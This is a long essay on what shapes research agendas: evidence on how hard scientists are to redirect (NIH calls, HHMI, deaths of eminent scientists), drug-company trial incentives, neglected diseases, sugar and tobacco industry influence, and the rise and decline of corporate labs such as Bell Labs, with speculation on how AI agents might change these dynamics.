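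One standard deviation is a small change of topic, which someone outside the field might not notice. Myers gives the example of a team that has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. A close next project would be to test a dengue vaccine in the same species. An average one would be to test a DNA vaccine against the monkey relative of HIV, also in rhesus monkeys. His estimate implies that the team would want four times the expected funding to choose the second project over the first.

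Closeness to a call had a much larger influence on who applied. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top percentile raised the chance of applying about 100 times as much as being at the 80th percentile did.

Myers attributes the resistance partly to the cost of equipment (a single instrument in a biomedical laboratory routinely costs more than $100,000) and partly to what scientists know and prefer. His estimate combines these causes without separating their contributions.

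Myers finds that targeted calls attracted more productive scientists, which may more than offset the extra cost. In *The Economics of Science*, a set of lecture slides, Myers (2024) adds that the winners produced at least as many publications as scientists funded through the open channel and stayed in their new direction afterward. An agency that pays for a change of topic therefore gains scientists who know the new area and have reasons to keep working on it, even after the agency has lost interest.

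These results apply to calls on the scale the NIH used at the time. A much larger program might work differently, for instance by drawing students into a field before they have specialized. The agency also aims many of its calls at subjects that scientists have left alone, perhaps because they find them unattractive, which could make redirection look more expensive than it usually is. Congressional pressure may make it look less expensive, because lobbying tends to favor diseases with promising science. Applicants can also describe old plans in the language of a new call, so some of the measured movement may reflect new wording rather than new research.

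### What happens when funders loosen their grip

In 1980, Mario Capecchi, a geneticist at the University of Utah, asked the NIH to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two of them but thought the third, an attempt to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells, had almost no chance of working. The agency awarded the grant but urged him to drop that project. He put nearly all his effort into it anyway, and four years later he had strong evidence that it worked. When he applied for renewal, the reviewers wrote, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice." He shared a Nobel Prize for the work in 2007.

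*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009; published 2011) begins with this story and examines what happens when a funder grants such latitude deliberately. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a large American charity, chooses "people, not projects." It typically appoints investigators for five years and renews them at least once. The first review is lenient, and investigators who are not renewed get two more years of funding. The usual NIH grant, by contrast, pays for a specified project for three to five years, and applicants often need to show preliminary results before they start.

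Manso had earlier explained why the difference might matter. A scientist who would lose her funding after one bad result will repeat what has worked before. To get her to try something new, a funder should tolerate early failure, reward long-term success, and promise not to end the contract after a poor start, even if ending it would then serve the funder's interest.

The test compared 73 investigators whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 life scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes but depended on ordinary grants. Because HHMI does not choose at random, the researchers estimated each scientist's chance of appointment from their record and used it to make the groups comparable. One version of the calculation gave more weight to prize winners who more closely resembled HHMI investigators, so a prize winner with an 80 percent chance of appointment counted five times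 (1 divided by 1 − 0.8), while one with a 20 percent chance counted 1.25 times.

By this estimate, HHMI support raised the number of papers a scientist published by 39 percent and the number in the most-cited 1 percent by 96 percent. HHMI investigators also published 35 percent more papers that did worse than anything they had written before their appointment. Azoulay and colleagues take this as a sign of riskier work, but the evidence is weak because total output rose by about as much, so the share of failures hardly changed. Their evidence on topics is better. After appointment, the investigators' papers carried newer keywords and were more likely to differ in subject from their earlier work.

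HHMI also gave its investigators generous budgets and prestige, and prestige can attract citations by itself. The weighting corrects only for qualities that appear in the record, and a panel that reviews candidates' work in depth may see promise missing from the record. The Nintil blog post *hhmi and nih* calls the effect perhaps "too good to be true" and questions whether the model would work beyond a small elite, a doubt it also attributes to Azoulay.

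Later research partly supports the skeptics. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) presented a national sample of academic researchers with hypothetical grants whose size and length varied at random, and asked how each would change their research strategy. Longer grants made researchers more willing to take risks only if they had tenure. Both longer and larger grants reduced researchers' emphasis on speed. All these effects were small, and researchers cared far more about the amount of money than how long it lasted. Myers and Tham conclude that a grant's design affects who applies more than what the winners do.

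This survey asked about imagined grants, and scientists may not foresee how they would behave with five years of secure funding. But if the conclusion is right, part of HHMI's success came from picking the right people. It is hard to judge how well funders in general do this. Bertolotti, Myers and Tham (2025) point out in *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science* that such a judgment would require estimates of each researcher's productivity, which have been elusive, partly because nobody has a good way to count units of knowledge.

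### How eminent scientists keep others out

Scientists who resist their funders may also make it harder for other scientists to pursue different ideas. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied what happened to research fields after 452 eminent life scientists died while still active, between 1975 and 2003. They used the same algorithm as Myers to find the articles closest to each scientist's recent papers, and treated each cluster as a small field. They compared 3,076 fields in which the eminent scientist had died with 31,142 similar fields in which the eminent scientist was still alive.

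After a star scientist died, publications by the star's former collaborators fell by 20.7 percent relative to the comparison fields, while publications by everyone else rose by 8.6 percent. Collaborators had written about 11 percent of the papers, so in a field with 100 papers a year, their output would fall from 11 to about 9 and everyone else's would rise from 89 to about 97. Both changes grew over the following years. NIH grants followed the same pattern.

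The newcomers mostly came from other fields, not from the star's established competitors. They drew on different earlier work, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. This suggests the field had been missing worthwhile questions while the star was alive, although citations measure attention better than social value.

Few stars seem to have kept outsiders away by controlling grants or journals. Outsiders appear to have been unwilling to challenge them, and more outsiders entered a field after a star's death if the star had been especially accomplished. Fewer entered if the field's members worked closely together, or if the star's surviving collaborators could limit access to funding or publication. In an earlier version of the paper, Azoulay and colleagues concluded that stars tend to hold on to their position "a bit too long."

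Deaths make a better natural experiment than HHMI appointments because, unlike appointments, they don't depend on a scientist's future promise. About half of the stars died after a long illness, which could have slowed their fields before they died, but outside work also rose after the sudden deaths. The main limitation is that the study covers biomedical research, most of which takes place in small, partly separate communities. Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying the result to fields such as pure mathematics or particle physics, where people collaborate differently.

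Polanyi describes scientists as following the progress of others working on related problems and contributing whatever that progress makes possible. Here, scientists working on related problems had contributions to make but stayed away until someone died.

### What changes when AI agents do the work

The scientists in these studies were hard to redirect to other research. This made it expensive for the NIH to get work done on a gap in its portfolio, and it let Capecchi do the work that won him a Nobel Prize. A funder in this position has to spend more to get work on good priorities, but its mistaken priorities do less damage.

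In his lectures, Myers sets out Acemoglu's more general argument for why such stubbornness can be useful. Suppose one technology sells today, and there is an even chance that demand will switch in the next period to an alternative that cannot yet be sold. An improvement makes either technology 20 percent better, but there is an 80 percent chance that a rival will build on it and take the market before the next period's sales. A scientist who thinks only of her own reward values a success in today's technology at 1.32 and a success in the alternative at 0.12, a ratio of 11 to 1. Society also benefits when rivals build on her work, so it values the two at about 1.90 and 0.70, a ratio of less than 3 to 1. Scientists who follow their own rewards will therefore neglect the alternative. Some work on it anyway because they trained in it, like it or disagree about the future, and their work makes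 everyone better off if demand does switch.

An AI agent has no career in the alternative technology and would not need four times the budget to leave it. How much cheaper redirection becomes depends on which of Myers's causes mattered most. Agents would remove most of the cost if scientists stay put mainly because of what they know and like, but a laboratory held back mainly by its equipment would be as hard to redirect as before. Since Myers could not separate the causes, his fourfold figure does not show how much of the cost would remain. Mathematics and software need little equipment apart from processors, and OpenAI took about a week to reallocate its processors in August 2026.

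If agents can move into a neglected field in a day, society has less need for specialists who stay there in case it becomes important. Relying on agents this way works well for questions they can answer quickly, but badly when the answer depends on years of observations or slow experiments, because nobody can go back and collect the data a specialist would have been gathering.

Automation could have either helped or ended Capecchi's third project. AI agents instructed to drop it would presumably have done so. But with labor nearly free, the agency might have funded a long shot it considered a waste of a scientist's time. The project still required four years of laboratory experiments, so automating the reasoning would have removed only part of the agency's reason to refuse.

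Manso's case for tolerating failure also changes. Funders need to protect scientists who fail because scientists fear losing their support, but an agent has no livelihood to lose. An owner who wants bold research can order a thousand unlikely attempts and decide what each one will be, without giving any researcher the freedom to choose. If HHMI did well because its investigators knew better than any committee what to try next, an owner would still gain by leaving that choice to whoever knows most, whether a person or an agent.

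People may also keep some of their old influence by supervising. A company could move a thousand agents from vaccines to batteries overnight, but the virologist who checks their work cannot become a battery chemist that fast. As long as agents need expert supervision, the supervisors will still face part of the cost of changing topics that Myers measured. Repeating his study on laboratories that use agents heavily would test directly what keeps scientists from changing topics. The main obstacle was knowledge if these scientists apply much more readily than others for calls far from their earlier topics, and taste or equipment if they still stay close to them.

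Automation could also weaken the influence of eminent scientists. An outsider who feared spending years on a challenge to a famous rival might risk a few weeks of agent time instead. The stars in the study died at a median age of 61, and their deaths gave outsiders an opening. If a company that owns the computing power comes to dominate a field in the same way, outsiders cannot count on a similar opening, because a company has no natural lifespan.

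## Evidence from medicine: questions without a profitable answer

Academic scientists change topics slowly even when a funder offers more money. A drug company assigns its staff to projects and can end any project that won't pay, so its research should follow expected revenue more closely. Medicine also has unusually good data. Registries list clinical trials by disease, and epidemiologists estimate how much illness and death each disease causes, so researchers can compare the work done on a disease with the harm it does.

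The economist Finkelstein estimated that for every extra dollar the industry expects to earn each year from vaccines against a disease, it spends about 6 cents more a year on developing them. *Making Practical Markets for Vaccines* cites this estimate in an argument against a plan to promise vaccine purchases in advance. Cancer drugs have brought very high returns. *Comparison of Sales Income and Research and Development Costs* cites a review that counted 4,006 randomized trials of them in 2017, about half of all pharmaceutical trials.

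### Trials that outlast the patent

Even within cancer research, companies favor some patients over others. Budish, Roin and Williams (2015), in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*, point out that American regulators had approved eight lung cancer drugs in the preceding five years, all for the most advanced form of the disease, but had never approved a drug to prevent lung cancer. One of the eight, Avastin, raised survival from 10.3 months to 12.3.

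Patents may be part of the explanation. An American patent lasts 20 years, and drug companies apply for one when they invent a compound, because a rival might patent it first if they waited. They then spend part of the 20 years on trials. A cancer trial usually has to show that patients live longer, so it takes more time when patients survive longer. Two prostate cancer trials published in 2011 show the difference. A company paid for a 3-year trial of a treatment for cancer that had spread, which followed patients for a median of about 13 months. The National Cancer Institute, a government agency, paid for an 18-year trial of a treatment for early-stage cancer, which followed patients for about 9 years.

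Society also loses when a drug arrives late, so a preference for quick projects is not in itself a distortion. Budish and colleagues therefore compare how fast the two sides lose interest. Let *c* be the years between invention and sale, and let *δ* be the value of a year's benefit relative to the same benefit one year earlier, allowing for the chance that a better drug has replaced this one. For a drug that passes its trials and loses all its profit when the patent ends, the discounted years of benefit are:

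- to the company: (*δ*^*c* − *δ*^20) / (1 − *δ*)
- to society: *δ*^*c* / (1 − *δ*)

If *δ* is 0.95, a drug that takes 3 years to reach the market gives the company 10.0 discounted years of benefit and society 17.1. A drug that takes 18 years gives the company 0.8 and society 7.9. The longer wait cuts the benefit to society by about half and to the company by 92 percent. Managers who care too much about quick results widen the gap. American law narrows it by restoring half a year of patent life to some drugs for each year in trials, up to five years.

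To see whether companies behave this way, Budish and colleagues matched cancer trials from 1973 to 2011 with records of how long patients lived.

| Patients in the trial | Share alive after five years | Number of trials |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer has returned | Very low | 17,679 |
| Cancer has spread to distant organs | About 10 percent | 11,923 |
| Cancer has spread nearby | About 50 percent | 10,404 |
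| Cancer is still in one place | About 70 percent | 6,083 |
| No cancer yet (prevention) | Not applicable | 523 |

Across 201 combinations of cancer type and stage, those with a survival rate 10 percentage points higher had, on average, 8.7 percent fewer trials. The pattern remained after adjusting for the number of patients or the years of life they lost.

Blood cancers help test whether early cancers get fewer trials because those trials take longer or because there are fewer scientific opportunities. Doctors can tell from blood counts whether a leukemia drug is working, and regulators accept that evidence in place of survival. This substitute, called a surrogate endpoint, keeps trials short even when patients live a long time. Among blood cancers, the number of trials did not fall as survival rose. Blood cancers might also be easier to study in general, but then they would have attracted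 more trials than other cancers at every level of survival. They attracted about the same number where patients die quickly and a surrogate saves little time.

This shows that shorter trials bring in more research, but a government would also do more research if trials were shorter. The evidence of a distortion comes from comparing publicly and privately funded trials. Where survival rates were 10 percentage points higher, there were about 9 percent fewer publicly funded trials and about 13 percent fewer privately funded ones. Public money paid for essentially all of the roughly 120 trials that lasted more than 20 years and had a known sponsor. About half the records listed no sponsor, which weakens the comparison only if the missing data are related to how long patients live. The history of prevention drugs also fits, since all six that regulators had approved relied on either surrogate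 endpoints or publicly funded trials.

Budish and colleagues also estimated how much life was lost to slow trials. If other cancers had seen the same gains as blood cancers between 1973 and 2003, average five-year survival would have been 13.2 percentage points higher, or about 1.07 more years of life per patient. For Americans diagnosed in 2003, that adds up to roughly 890,000 years of life, worth $89 billion at $100,000 a year. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from $7 billion to $172 billion. The estimate includes losses that would have occurred even with a selfless funder, so it overstates the harm from companies' incentives alone. It also assumes that blood cancers saw faster progress because their trials were shorter, which is plausible but hard to prove. The data also can't separate the effect of patents from that of impatient managers.

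*Research Priorities and Resource Allocation in the Investigation of New Drugs*, a later study, reports a conflicting pattern. It finds that companies mainly sponsor trials on breast, lung, prostate and colorectal cancer, three of which have high survival rates even at a fairly advanced stage. But these cancers are also very common. Budish and colleagues adjusted for market size, whereas a simple count of trials does not separate the effect of a large market from that of long survival.

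Automated research would leave much of this problem in place. Agents could design a prostate cancer trial in an afternoon, but it would still take years to see whether the treatment helped patients. A reliable surrogate endpoint would save far more time, but companies leave that kind of research to others. The Framingham Heart Study, which the American government funded for decades, identified high blood pressure and LDL cholesterol as major risks for heart disease. Companies could then win approval for heart drugs by showing that the drugs lowered either one. Any company could use the finding, so none had much reason to pay for the research. Agents could search existing medical records for similar markers, but someone would still have to follow patients long enough to check those markers.

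### Diseases of people who cannot pay

Companies also neglect diseases whose patients are poor. The best-known figure is the "10/90 gap," the claim that less than 10 percent of health research spending goes to diseases that cause 90 percent of the world's ill health. The claim goes back to a 1990 commission. *Poverty-related and neglected diseases* reports the underlying figures as less than 5 percent of spending going to diseases specific to developing countries, where 93 percent of preventable deaths occurred. The spending figure covers only those diseases, but many people in poor countries die of conditions such as heart disease, which rich countries study heavily.

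A like-for-like comparison gives a smaller but still very large gap. The same paper finds that 26 neglected diseases of poverty caused 14 percent of the global disease burden in 2010 but received 1.3 percent of health research spending, less than a tenth of a proportional share. Within the group, spending ranged from $1 to $9,571 for each year of healthy life lost, with a median of $28. New drugs follow a similar pattern. According to *Aid alignment for global health research*, only 21 of the 1,556 drugs that reached the market over about 30 years were for neglected diseases, even counting malaria and tuberculosis.

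More recent figures measure spending but not disease burden. Impact Global Health's *Smart Decisions* (2025), based on the G-FINDER survey of funders, put worldwide spending on neglected-disease research at $4.17 billion in 2023, nearly $650 million below its 2018 peak. According to TB Alliance's *Funding for TB and Neglected Disease Research Must Increase* (2025), tuberculosis research received $806 million in 2023, although governments agreed that year on a target of $5 billion annually.

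Disease burden is only a rough standard for how much research a disease should get. One disease can cause great suffering but offer no promising line of research, while another might need only one more trial. *On the Unfairness of the 'Fair-share Principle' for Health Research* criticizes the proportional rule on ethical grounds but shares the concern about the gap. Still, differences in scientific promise would have to be extreme to justify a tenfold shortfall across 26 diseases.

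Public and charitable money has filled part of the gap left by profit-driven research. Governments supplied 63 percent of funding for neglected-disease research in 2023, according to G-FINDER data. Funding has declined recently, partly because funders needed to spend less on pneumonia and meningitis vaccines after new ones reached the market. The nonprofit developer DNDi, founded more than two decades ago, works on diseases including sleeping sickness, Chagas disease and mycetoma.

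Public and philanthropic funding has its own weaknesses. The government share in 2023 was a record low, and a single donor, the Gates Foundation, provided 83 percent of philanthropic funding. Research on a question that no company wants to pursue therefore often depends on one foundation's priorities. Viergever (2013), in *The mismatch between the health research and development (R&D) that is needed*, blames the imbalance partly on public and charitable funders who don't coordinate their choices. Political decisions can also cut this funding quickly. DNDi's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) describes the beginnings of drastic cuts to global health programs that year.

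It is still unclear whether AI drug discovery in 2025 and 2026 has gone to neglected diseases or to large markets. The funding data stop at 2023, and funding would be a poor measure anyway if AI makes discovery cheap. A better test would be to calculate what share of the AI-discovered compounds that have entered human trials are for neglected diseases, and compare it with those diseases' earlier 1.3 percent share of new drugs.

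There are reasons to expect AI to favor diseases with large markets. It mainly lowers the cost of finding promising compounds, and neglected diseases often have such compounds but lack the money to test them. The drug company GSK had a malaria vaccine candidate on the shelf for 15 years and apparently began trials only when outside funders helped pay for them. If trial funding stays the same, cheaper discovery could leave more candidates untested. A nonprofit with a fixed budget would gain more, since it could put its savings on discovery toward trials. AI may also find new uses for old drugs, as Co-Scientist did in the liver fibrosis work. But once a drug's patent has expired, any manufacturer can profit from a new use, so a public or charitable funder may again have to pay for the trial.

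### How sponsors influence which questions get asked

Companies influence medical research beyond their own laboratories by sponsoring academics. The University of Sydney's *Why industry influence on research agendas must be addressed* (2018) summarizes a review by Alice Fabbri and colleagues of 36 studies on how this sponsorship affects the choice of research questions. Nineteen of the studies compared topics by sponsor and found that industry favors products and processes it can sell. Drug and device makers fund work on drugs and devices. Food companies fund more work on single nutrients, which they can add to a product and advertise, than on whole diets.

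Seven other studies used internal company documents, which showed deliberate efforts to build research programs that supported an industry's policy positions or protected it from lawsuits. In the remaining ten, researchers described their own experience. Those with industry funding tended to move toward applied work with commercial uses, and researchers' views on industry's proper role tended to align with whether they accepted its funding.

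Differences in topic don't prove that sponsors pushed other questions out. A food company may pay for vitamin studies that nobody else would have done, leaving public research on diets untouched. *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* notes that some studies found no significant shift in academic agendas from commercial ties. It adds that most of this work relies on case studies or on asking researchers, who may not notice what influences them.

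The evidence is more troubling when sponsors choose topics that shift blame away from their products. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* describes a study of projects sponsored by food companies, in which 40 percent concerned physical inactivity and 10 percent concerned the consumption of highly processed foods. Only two companies, one of them Coca-Cola, had disclosed enough detail to analyze, so the percentages may not hold for the whole industry. The National Academies' *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research* (2023) reports a starker case from Lisa Bero, a co-author of Fabbri's review. Five tobacco companies funded a Center for Indoor Air Research. Its peer-reviewed projects included studies of carpet fumes and of whether office plants improve the air, which Bero calls "distracting research." None focused on secondhand smoke.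 The center did fund work on secondhand smoke outside peer review, and that work appeared in court cases.

### Sugar and the plan to end tooth decay

The sugar industry is the best-documented example of an industry influencing a public research program. Kearns, Glantz and Schmidt (2015), in *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda*, reconstructed that influence from 319 documents in the papers of a chemist who had advised the industry. By 1950 the industry's research foundation accepted that sugar was implicated in tooth decay, but its stated aim was to find ways to control decay other than eating less sugar and similar foods.

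In the late 1960s the foundation helped pay for research on an enzyme to break up dental plaque and a vaccine against tooth decay. It contributed $12,000 over several years, while candy and chocolate makers covered most of the $120,000 annual budget. Government scientists had already tried a decay vaccine in hamsters without success.

Meanwhile the National Institute of Dental Research, a federal agency, was planning a program to eliminate tooth decay within a decade. Eight of the nine members of the committee that set its priorities also sat on a panel the sugar industry convened in October 1969. The ninth was Robert Fitzgerald, whose work had helped identify sugar as the worst food for teeth. The industry then sent the agency its own review of the field. In its 1971 call for research proposals, the agency copied or closely paraphrased 78 percent of that review. Those passages made up 40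 percent of the call's section on research priorities.

The call left out a test to rank foods by how much decay they cause. The agency's advisers had discussed such a test at a 1970 meeting, and nobody there opposed it. Most of the priorities the call included failed, apart from fluoride treatments and protective coatings for teeth. Decay in children fell by more than 30 percent over the 1970s, but 64 percent of children still had it in 1980. Later proposals to restrict advertising and school sales of harmful foods failed partly because regulators had no accepted test for identifying those foods.

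The documents come from one side, and Kearns and colleagues could not interview the people involved. They acknowledge that it is unclear why the agency considered eating less sugar impractical. The agency's scientific director had told an industry meeting that it was impractical a month before the panel met, so the industry may have reinforced a view that officials already held. Even so, the industry supplied much of the wording of a public research agenda on a subject where it had much to lose.

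### Unprofitable and unwelcome questions

For a drug company, a sleeping sickness drug would earn too little to cover its cost. The sugar industry had a different problem with a ranking of harmful foods, which could have reduced sugar sales. The industry would have been better off without the ranking even if the research had cost nothing.

To add a similar case to the earlier farming example, suppose a fourth question is whether the company's seed coating kills bees. A public answer would be worth $80,000 to society but would cost the company an expected $30,000 in lost sales. The company won't fund the study at $40,000, at $4,000 or even at zero, and it would pay up to $30,000 to prevent it. By contrast, the company began to fund the planting-date study once cheaper labor brought its cost below $5,000. Cheaper research can lead a company to fund a study whose answer is worth little to it,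 but not one whose answer it expects to lose money from.

A sugar-funded study of rats shows how a funder can stop research by withdrawing its money. *Sugar industry sponsorship of germ-free rodent studies* (Kearns, Apollonio and Glantz, 2017) describes Project 259, which a sugar industry foundation gave to W. F. R. Pover at the University of Birmingham in 1968. He compared rats raised without gut bacteria with ordinary rats to learn whether bacteria explain why sugar and starch affect blood fats differently. An early experiment also suggested that rats on a sugar diet might have higher activity of an enzyme that other researchers had linked to bladder cancer. In August 1970 Pover reported promising results on blood fats and asked for more time. The foundation had supported him for 27 months but refused to fund the last 12 weeks, and an executive rated the project's value as "nil." Kearns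 and colleagues found no published results from the project.

They infer the motive from the timing and from internal reports in which the foundation treated the findings as real. The results were preliminary, and Pover may have failed to publish for other reasons. *The Impact of Free Sugar on Human Health* notes that some people dispute related claims about the industry's influence on heart research. But the foundation knew what the results so far suggested and that Pover had no other funder lined up.

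Project 259 also shows that a company can want to know something it doesn't want published. Kearns and colleagues note that tobacco companies often studied the health effects of smoking decades before other scientists did and withheld unfavorable results. Knowing about a danger early can help a company change its product or prepare for lawsuits. Cheap automated research could therefore lead companies to study their own products more without publishing more of what they find.

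Drug companies also face unwelcome questions about drugs that work. One is whether a rival's drug works better. A 2006 overview of company-funded trials found that most compared the company's drug with a placebo, another of its own products or a different dose of the same drug. Another question is whether patients could manage with less of a drug. *Independent cancer research in low- and middle-income countries* describes SONIA, a publicly funded trial of an expensive type of breast cancer drug. Doctors gave it to some patients only after a first treatment had stopped working. Waiting did not shorten the time before the disease progressed, and it substantially lowered costs because patients took the drug for less time. Delaying the drug therefore saves insurers and health services money but reduces the manufacturer's sales.

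Unwelcome questions therefore need a different funder, and one is easier to find when research is cheaper. A beekeepers' association that could never raise 40 for the study of the seed coating might raise 4. But cheap labor also lets the seed company commission many more studies of mites, weather and other causes of bee deaths. The association can buy the samples of the coating it needs, whereas outsiders who want to study harms from an AI company's unreleased models have to ask the company for access. The association also has to suspect a problem before it can investigate. Anyone could have bought sugar and rats and repeated Pover's experiment, but few people outside the industry knew what he had found.

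## The history of corporate laboratories

For much of the 20th century, a few large American firms hired leading scientists, let them choose many of their own questions, including some with no obvious payoff, and allowed them to publish the results. From the 1980s on, most of these firms cut back on this research. The companies that now own the most computing power might revive the practice, but the earlier firms did it under unusual conditions.

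### Why companies built laboratories

In the 1870s and 1880s, leading American companies bought most of their inventions from outsiders and used their own laboratories mainly to test what they bought. By the First World War, some of them needed science that universities were not producing. Arora and Belenzon (2023), in *The Changing Structure of American Innovation*, report that in the 1920s and 1930s companies were most inclined to invest in research if they used advanced technology in fields where American universities lagged, such as electronics and polymer chemistry. DuPont, which had started out in explosives and lacquers, developed nylon through its research on polymers. In the 1960s, DuPont scientists published more articles in the country's main chemistry journal than researchers at MIT and Caltech combined.

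Many of these companies had few competitors, so they had little to lose if a finding leaked, which eased the ownership problem that Arrow described. Nelson had pointed out in 1959 that large firms have another advantage, because a company with many lines of business is more likely to have a use for whatever its scientists happen to find.

### How Bell Labs chose its questions

Bell Laboratories was the research arm of the Bell System, AT&T's telephone monopoly. *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) reports that the Bell System employed a million people in 1974 and provided more than 85 percent of local telephone service. Its revenue was equal to 1.7 percent of the American economy, a larger share than Apple's in 2020.

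Because AT&T was a regulated monopoly, it could charge its customers for research. MIT Technology Review's *Bell Labs Is Dead, Long Live Bell Labs*, written in the late 1990s, calls this a "research tax" on every call and sale. By the early 1980s, Bell Labs had about 25,000 employees and an annual budget of $2 billion, or roughly $7 billion in today's money. Most employees did engineering. In the late 1990s only about 1,300 of some 24,000 worked in research, and that share had always been small.

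Mervin Kelly, who led Bell Labs after the Second World War, thought that first-rate scientists could not be told exactly what to pursue. He asked only that their topics have some chance of improving AT&T's products and services. *Resuscitating industrial research without monopoly money* (Riordan, 2010) describes how this worked for the transistor. In early 1946, William Shockley asked a new colleague, John Bardeen, to find out why the group's attempts to build a semiconductor amplifier had failed. Bardeen suggested that electrons trapped on the surface were blocking the electric field. The labs then encouraged him and Walter Brattain to do basic research on these surface states. More than a year later, an accidental discovery during that work led them to the first transistor.

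AT&T could wait for such results. Jon Gertner, who wrote a history of the labs, notes in an article excerpted in Slashdot's *What Made Bell Labs So Successful?* (2026) that engineers there first sketched a cellular telephone network in the late 1940s and began testing one in Chicago only in the late 1970s. He also thinks the labs benefited because the telephone network kept producing hard problems and scientists knew AT&T would use a good solution.

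AT&T therefore chose the area and left many of the specific questions to its scientists, but it kept the right to decide what happened to the results. In 1934 Clarence Hickman developed an answering machine at Bell Labs. AT&T's managers kept it secret instead of patenting or selling it, because they expected people to use the telephone less if they feared being recorded. Watzinger and Schnitzer think AT&T held back for the reason Arrow gave, to protect its existing profits.

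### Opening the patents in 1956

The US government sued AT&T in 1949 for monopolizing telephone equipment. In 1956 the two sides settled through a consent decree, an agreement that a court enforces. AT&T avoided a breakup, but it had to license all its existing patents for free and keep out of every industry except telecommunications. The decree opened up 7,820 patents, or 1.3 percent of all US patents in force. More than half were mainly useful outside telecommunications, partly because of Bell Labs' wartime work and partly because of its basic research.

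*How antitrust enforcement can spur innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) measured the effect by counting how often other companies' later patents cited the ones AT&T had opened. Over the first five years, citations rose by 17 percent relative to those of similar patents from other firms, or about 1,000 more in all. Young companies, small companies and independent inventors accounted for more than two-thirds of the increase.

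Almost none of the innovation that resulted from free access to AT&T's patents came from telecommunications, the industry the lawsuit against the company was about. AT&T's local telephone companies bought their equipment from its own manufacturer, Western Electric, and refused to connect anyone else's telephones. A rival could use the patents for free but had no way to reach customers. In other industries, outsiders could build on the laboratory's work without needing anything else from AT&T. Free access to results gave outsiders a wider choice of research questions only where AT&T did not also control something else the work required.

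### After the break-up

A second lawsuit, filed in 1974, ended with AT&T giving up its local telephone companies on January 1, 1984. AT&T now had to compete for customers, and Riordan writes that it became increasingly hard to justify research that might not pay off within several years.

Bell Labs changed gradually after AT&T's break-up. AT&T raised its research and development budget from about $2 billion at the break-up to about $2.7 billion in 1988, and still gave about a tenth of the labs' budget to basic research. The deeper changes came in the 1990s, when managers cut back robotics and areas of physics such as superconductivity, expanded work on software and networking, and put about half the researchers on joint projects with business units. Scores of senior scientists left. Yet MIT Technology Review reports that Bell Labs led the world in citations to high-impact papers in the physical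 sciences from 1990 to 1997. At the end of that period it still employed an astrophysicist to map dark matter and a biologist to study how slugs remember smells. Both also did applied work. The biologist, for example, helped develop an electronic nose that let checkout machines tell broccoli from lettuce.

To estimate how the break-up affected the labs' inventions, Watzinger and Schnitzer compared Bell with a group made up of IBM, Kodak and General Electric, weighted to match Bell's patenting before 1982. Bell's successor companies then filed about 107 fewer patents a year than this group, a drop of 24 percent. But in a similar comparison, they filed about 16 more patents a year that ranked among the most-cited tenth in their field, an increase of 37 percent.

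These figures suggest that Bell dropped its less important projects first. They don't show whether its scientists kept their freedom, because much open-ended research never leads to a patentable invention. Watzinger and Schnitzer also point to four Nobel Prizes and three Turing Awards, computing's highest honor, for work done at the labs between 1982 and 1990. But the labs had hired many of the winners before the break-up, so the prizes may have resulted more from the monopoly than from what followed.

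The effect was clearer outside Bell, whose monopoly had funded curiosity-driven research in its own laboratory while making many questions unprofitable for everyone else. Patenting by American inventors in telecommunications rose by 19 percent relative to similar technologies, or about 1,065 patents a year, even after subtracting Bell's decline. The inventors also tried a wider range of approaches, with the number of narrow technical categories that had at least one new patent rising by about 9 percent.

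### Why large firms withdrew from science

Other companies learned that they could make a great discovery and earn little from it. Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) invented the graphical user interface, which lets people use a computer through images on a screen instead of typed commands. Apple and Microsoft made most of the money from it. Fairchild Semiconductor had trouble getting results from its laboratory into its products. When Robert Noyce and Gordon Moore left Fairchild to found Intel in 1968, they chose not to have a separate research laboratory.

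Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi, in *The decline of science in corporate R&D*, measured this retreat by linking 4,608 publicly traded American companies to 452,297 scientific articles that their employees wrote or co-wrote between 1980 and 2006. Part of the decline came from new companies that published little or nothing. But companies that were already publishing in the early 1980s also published less, going from about 19 articles a year to about 14 a decade later. Articles in leading journals fell by about a third, while those in the least influential journals hardly changed.

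Corporate patenting increased as publishing declined. IBM published 1,212 articles in 1992 and 602 in 2006, while its patents rose from 853 to 3,626. At DuPont, according to Arora and Belenzon, articles fell from 749 in 1994 to 245 in 2015, while patents more than doubled.

Companies may have published less research because they gained less from it, because it cost more, or because they did as much as before but left more of it unpublished. Arora and colleagues tried to distinguish these explanations by looking at how much investors paid for companies' past research. A company's existing research should have gained value if new research had become more expensive, and lost value if research had become less useful to the company that did it.

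It lost value. In the 1980s, among companies with established research programs, having 1 percent more published research went with a market value about 0.06 percent higher. By the end of the 1990s, the figure was about 0.02 percent. The average company in this group was worth $4,224 million and had a stock of 286 articles, weighted by citations and reduced with age. The market value that went with one article was therefore:

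- in the 1980s: 0.06 × $4,224 million / 286, or about $0.9 million
- by the end of the 1990s: 0.02 × $4,224 million / 286, or about $0.3 million

The value of patents showed no such decline. These are correlations, and investors may misjudge science, but managers behaved the same way when they bought other companies. In the earlier part of a sample of 26,884 acquisitions, they paid more for companies that had published more, but in the later part they didn't. This counts against the idea that companies had only become more secretive, since a buyer would still want good unpublished science. Scientists at companies acquired between 1997 and 2004 also published about a third less after the acquisition.

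Meanwhile, companies kept using science in their inventions but left more of the research for others to fund. The companies' patents cited scientific articles more often over time, and the average age of the cited articles stayed at about ten years. Arora and colleagues conclude that the private value of doing research had fallen while its social value had not.

The study lists several possible reasons for the fall in private value but does not test them. Companies had narrowed their business and had fewer uses for an unexpected result. Many faced more competition. Investors had become less patient, and by 2010 they held a share for four months on average. Companies could also buy inventions from universities and start-ups. *A theory of the US innovation ecosystem* (Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi, 2019) suggests that universities first made corporate laboratories possible by training their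 scientists and later undermined them by supplying start-ups with ideas.

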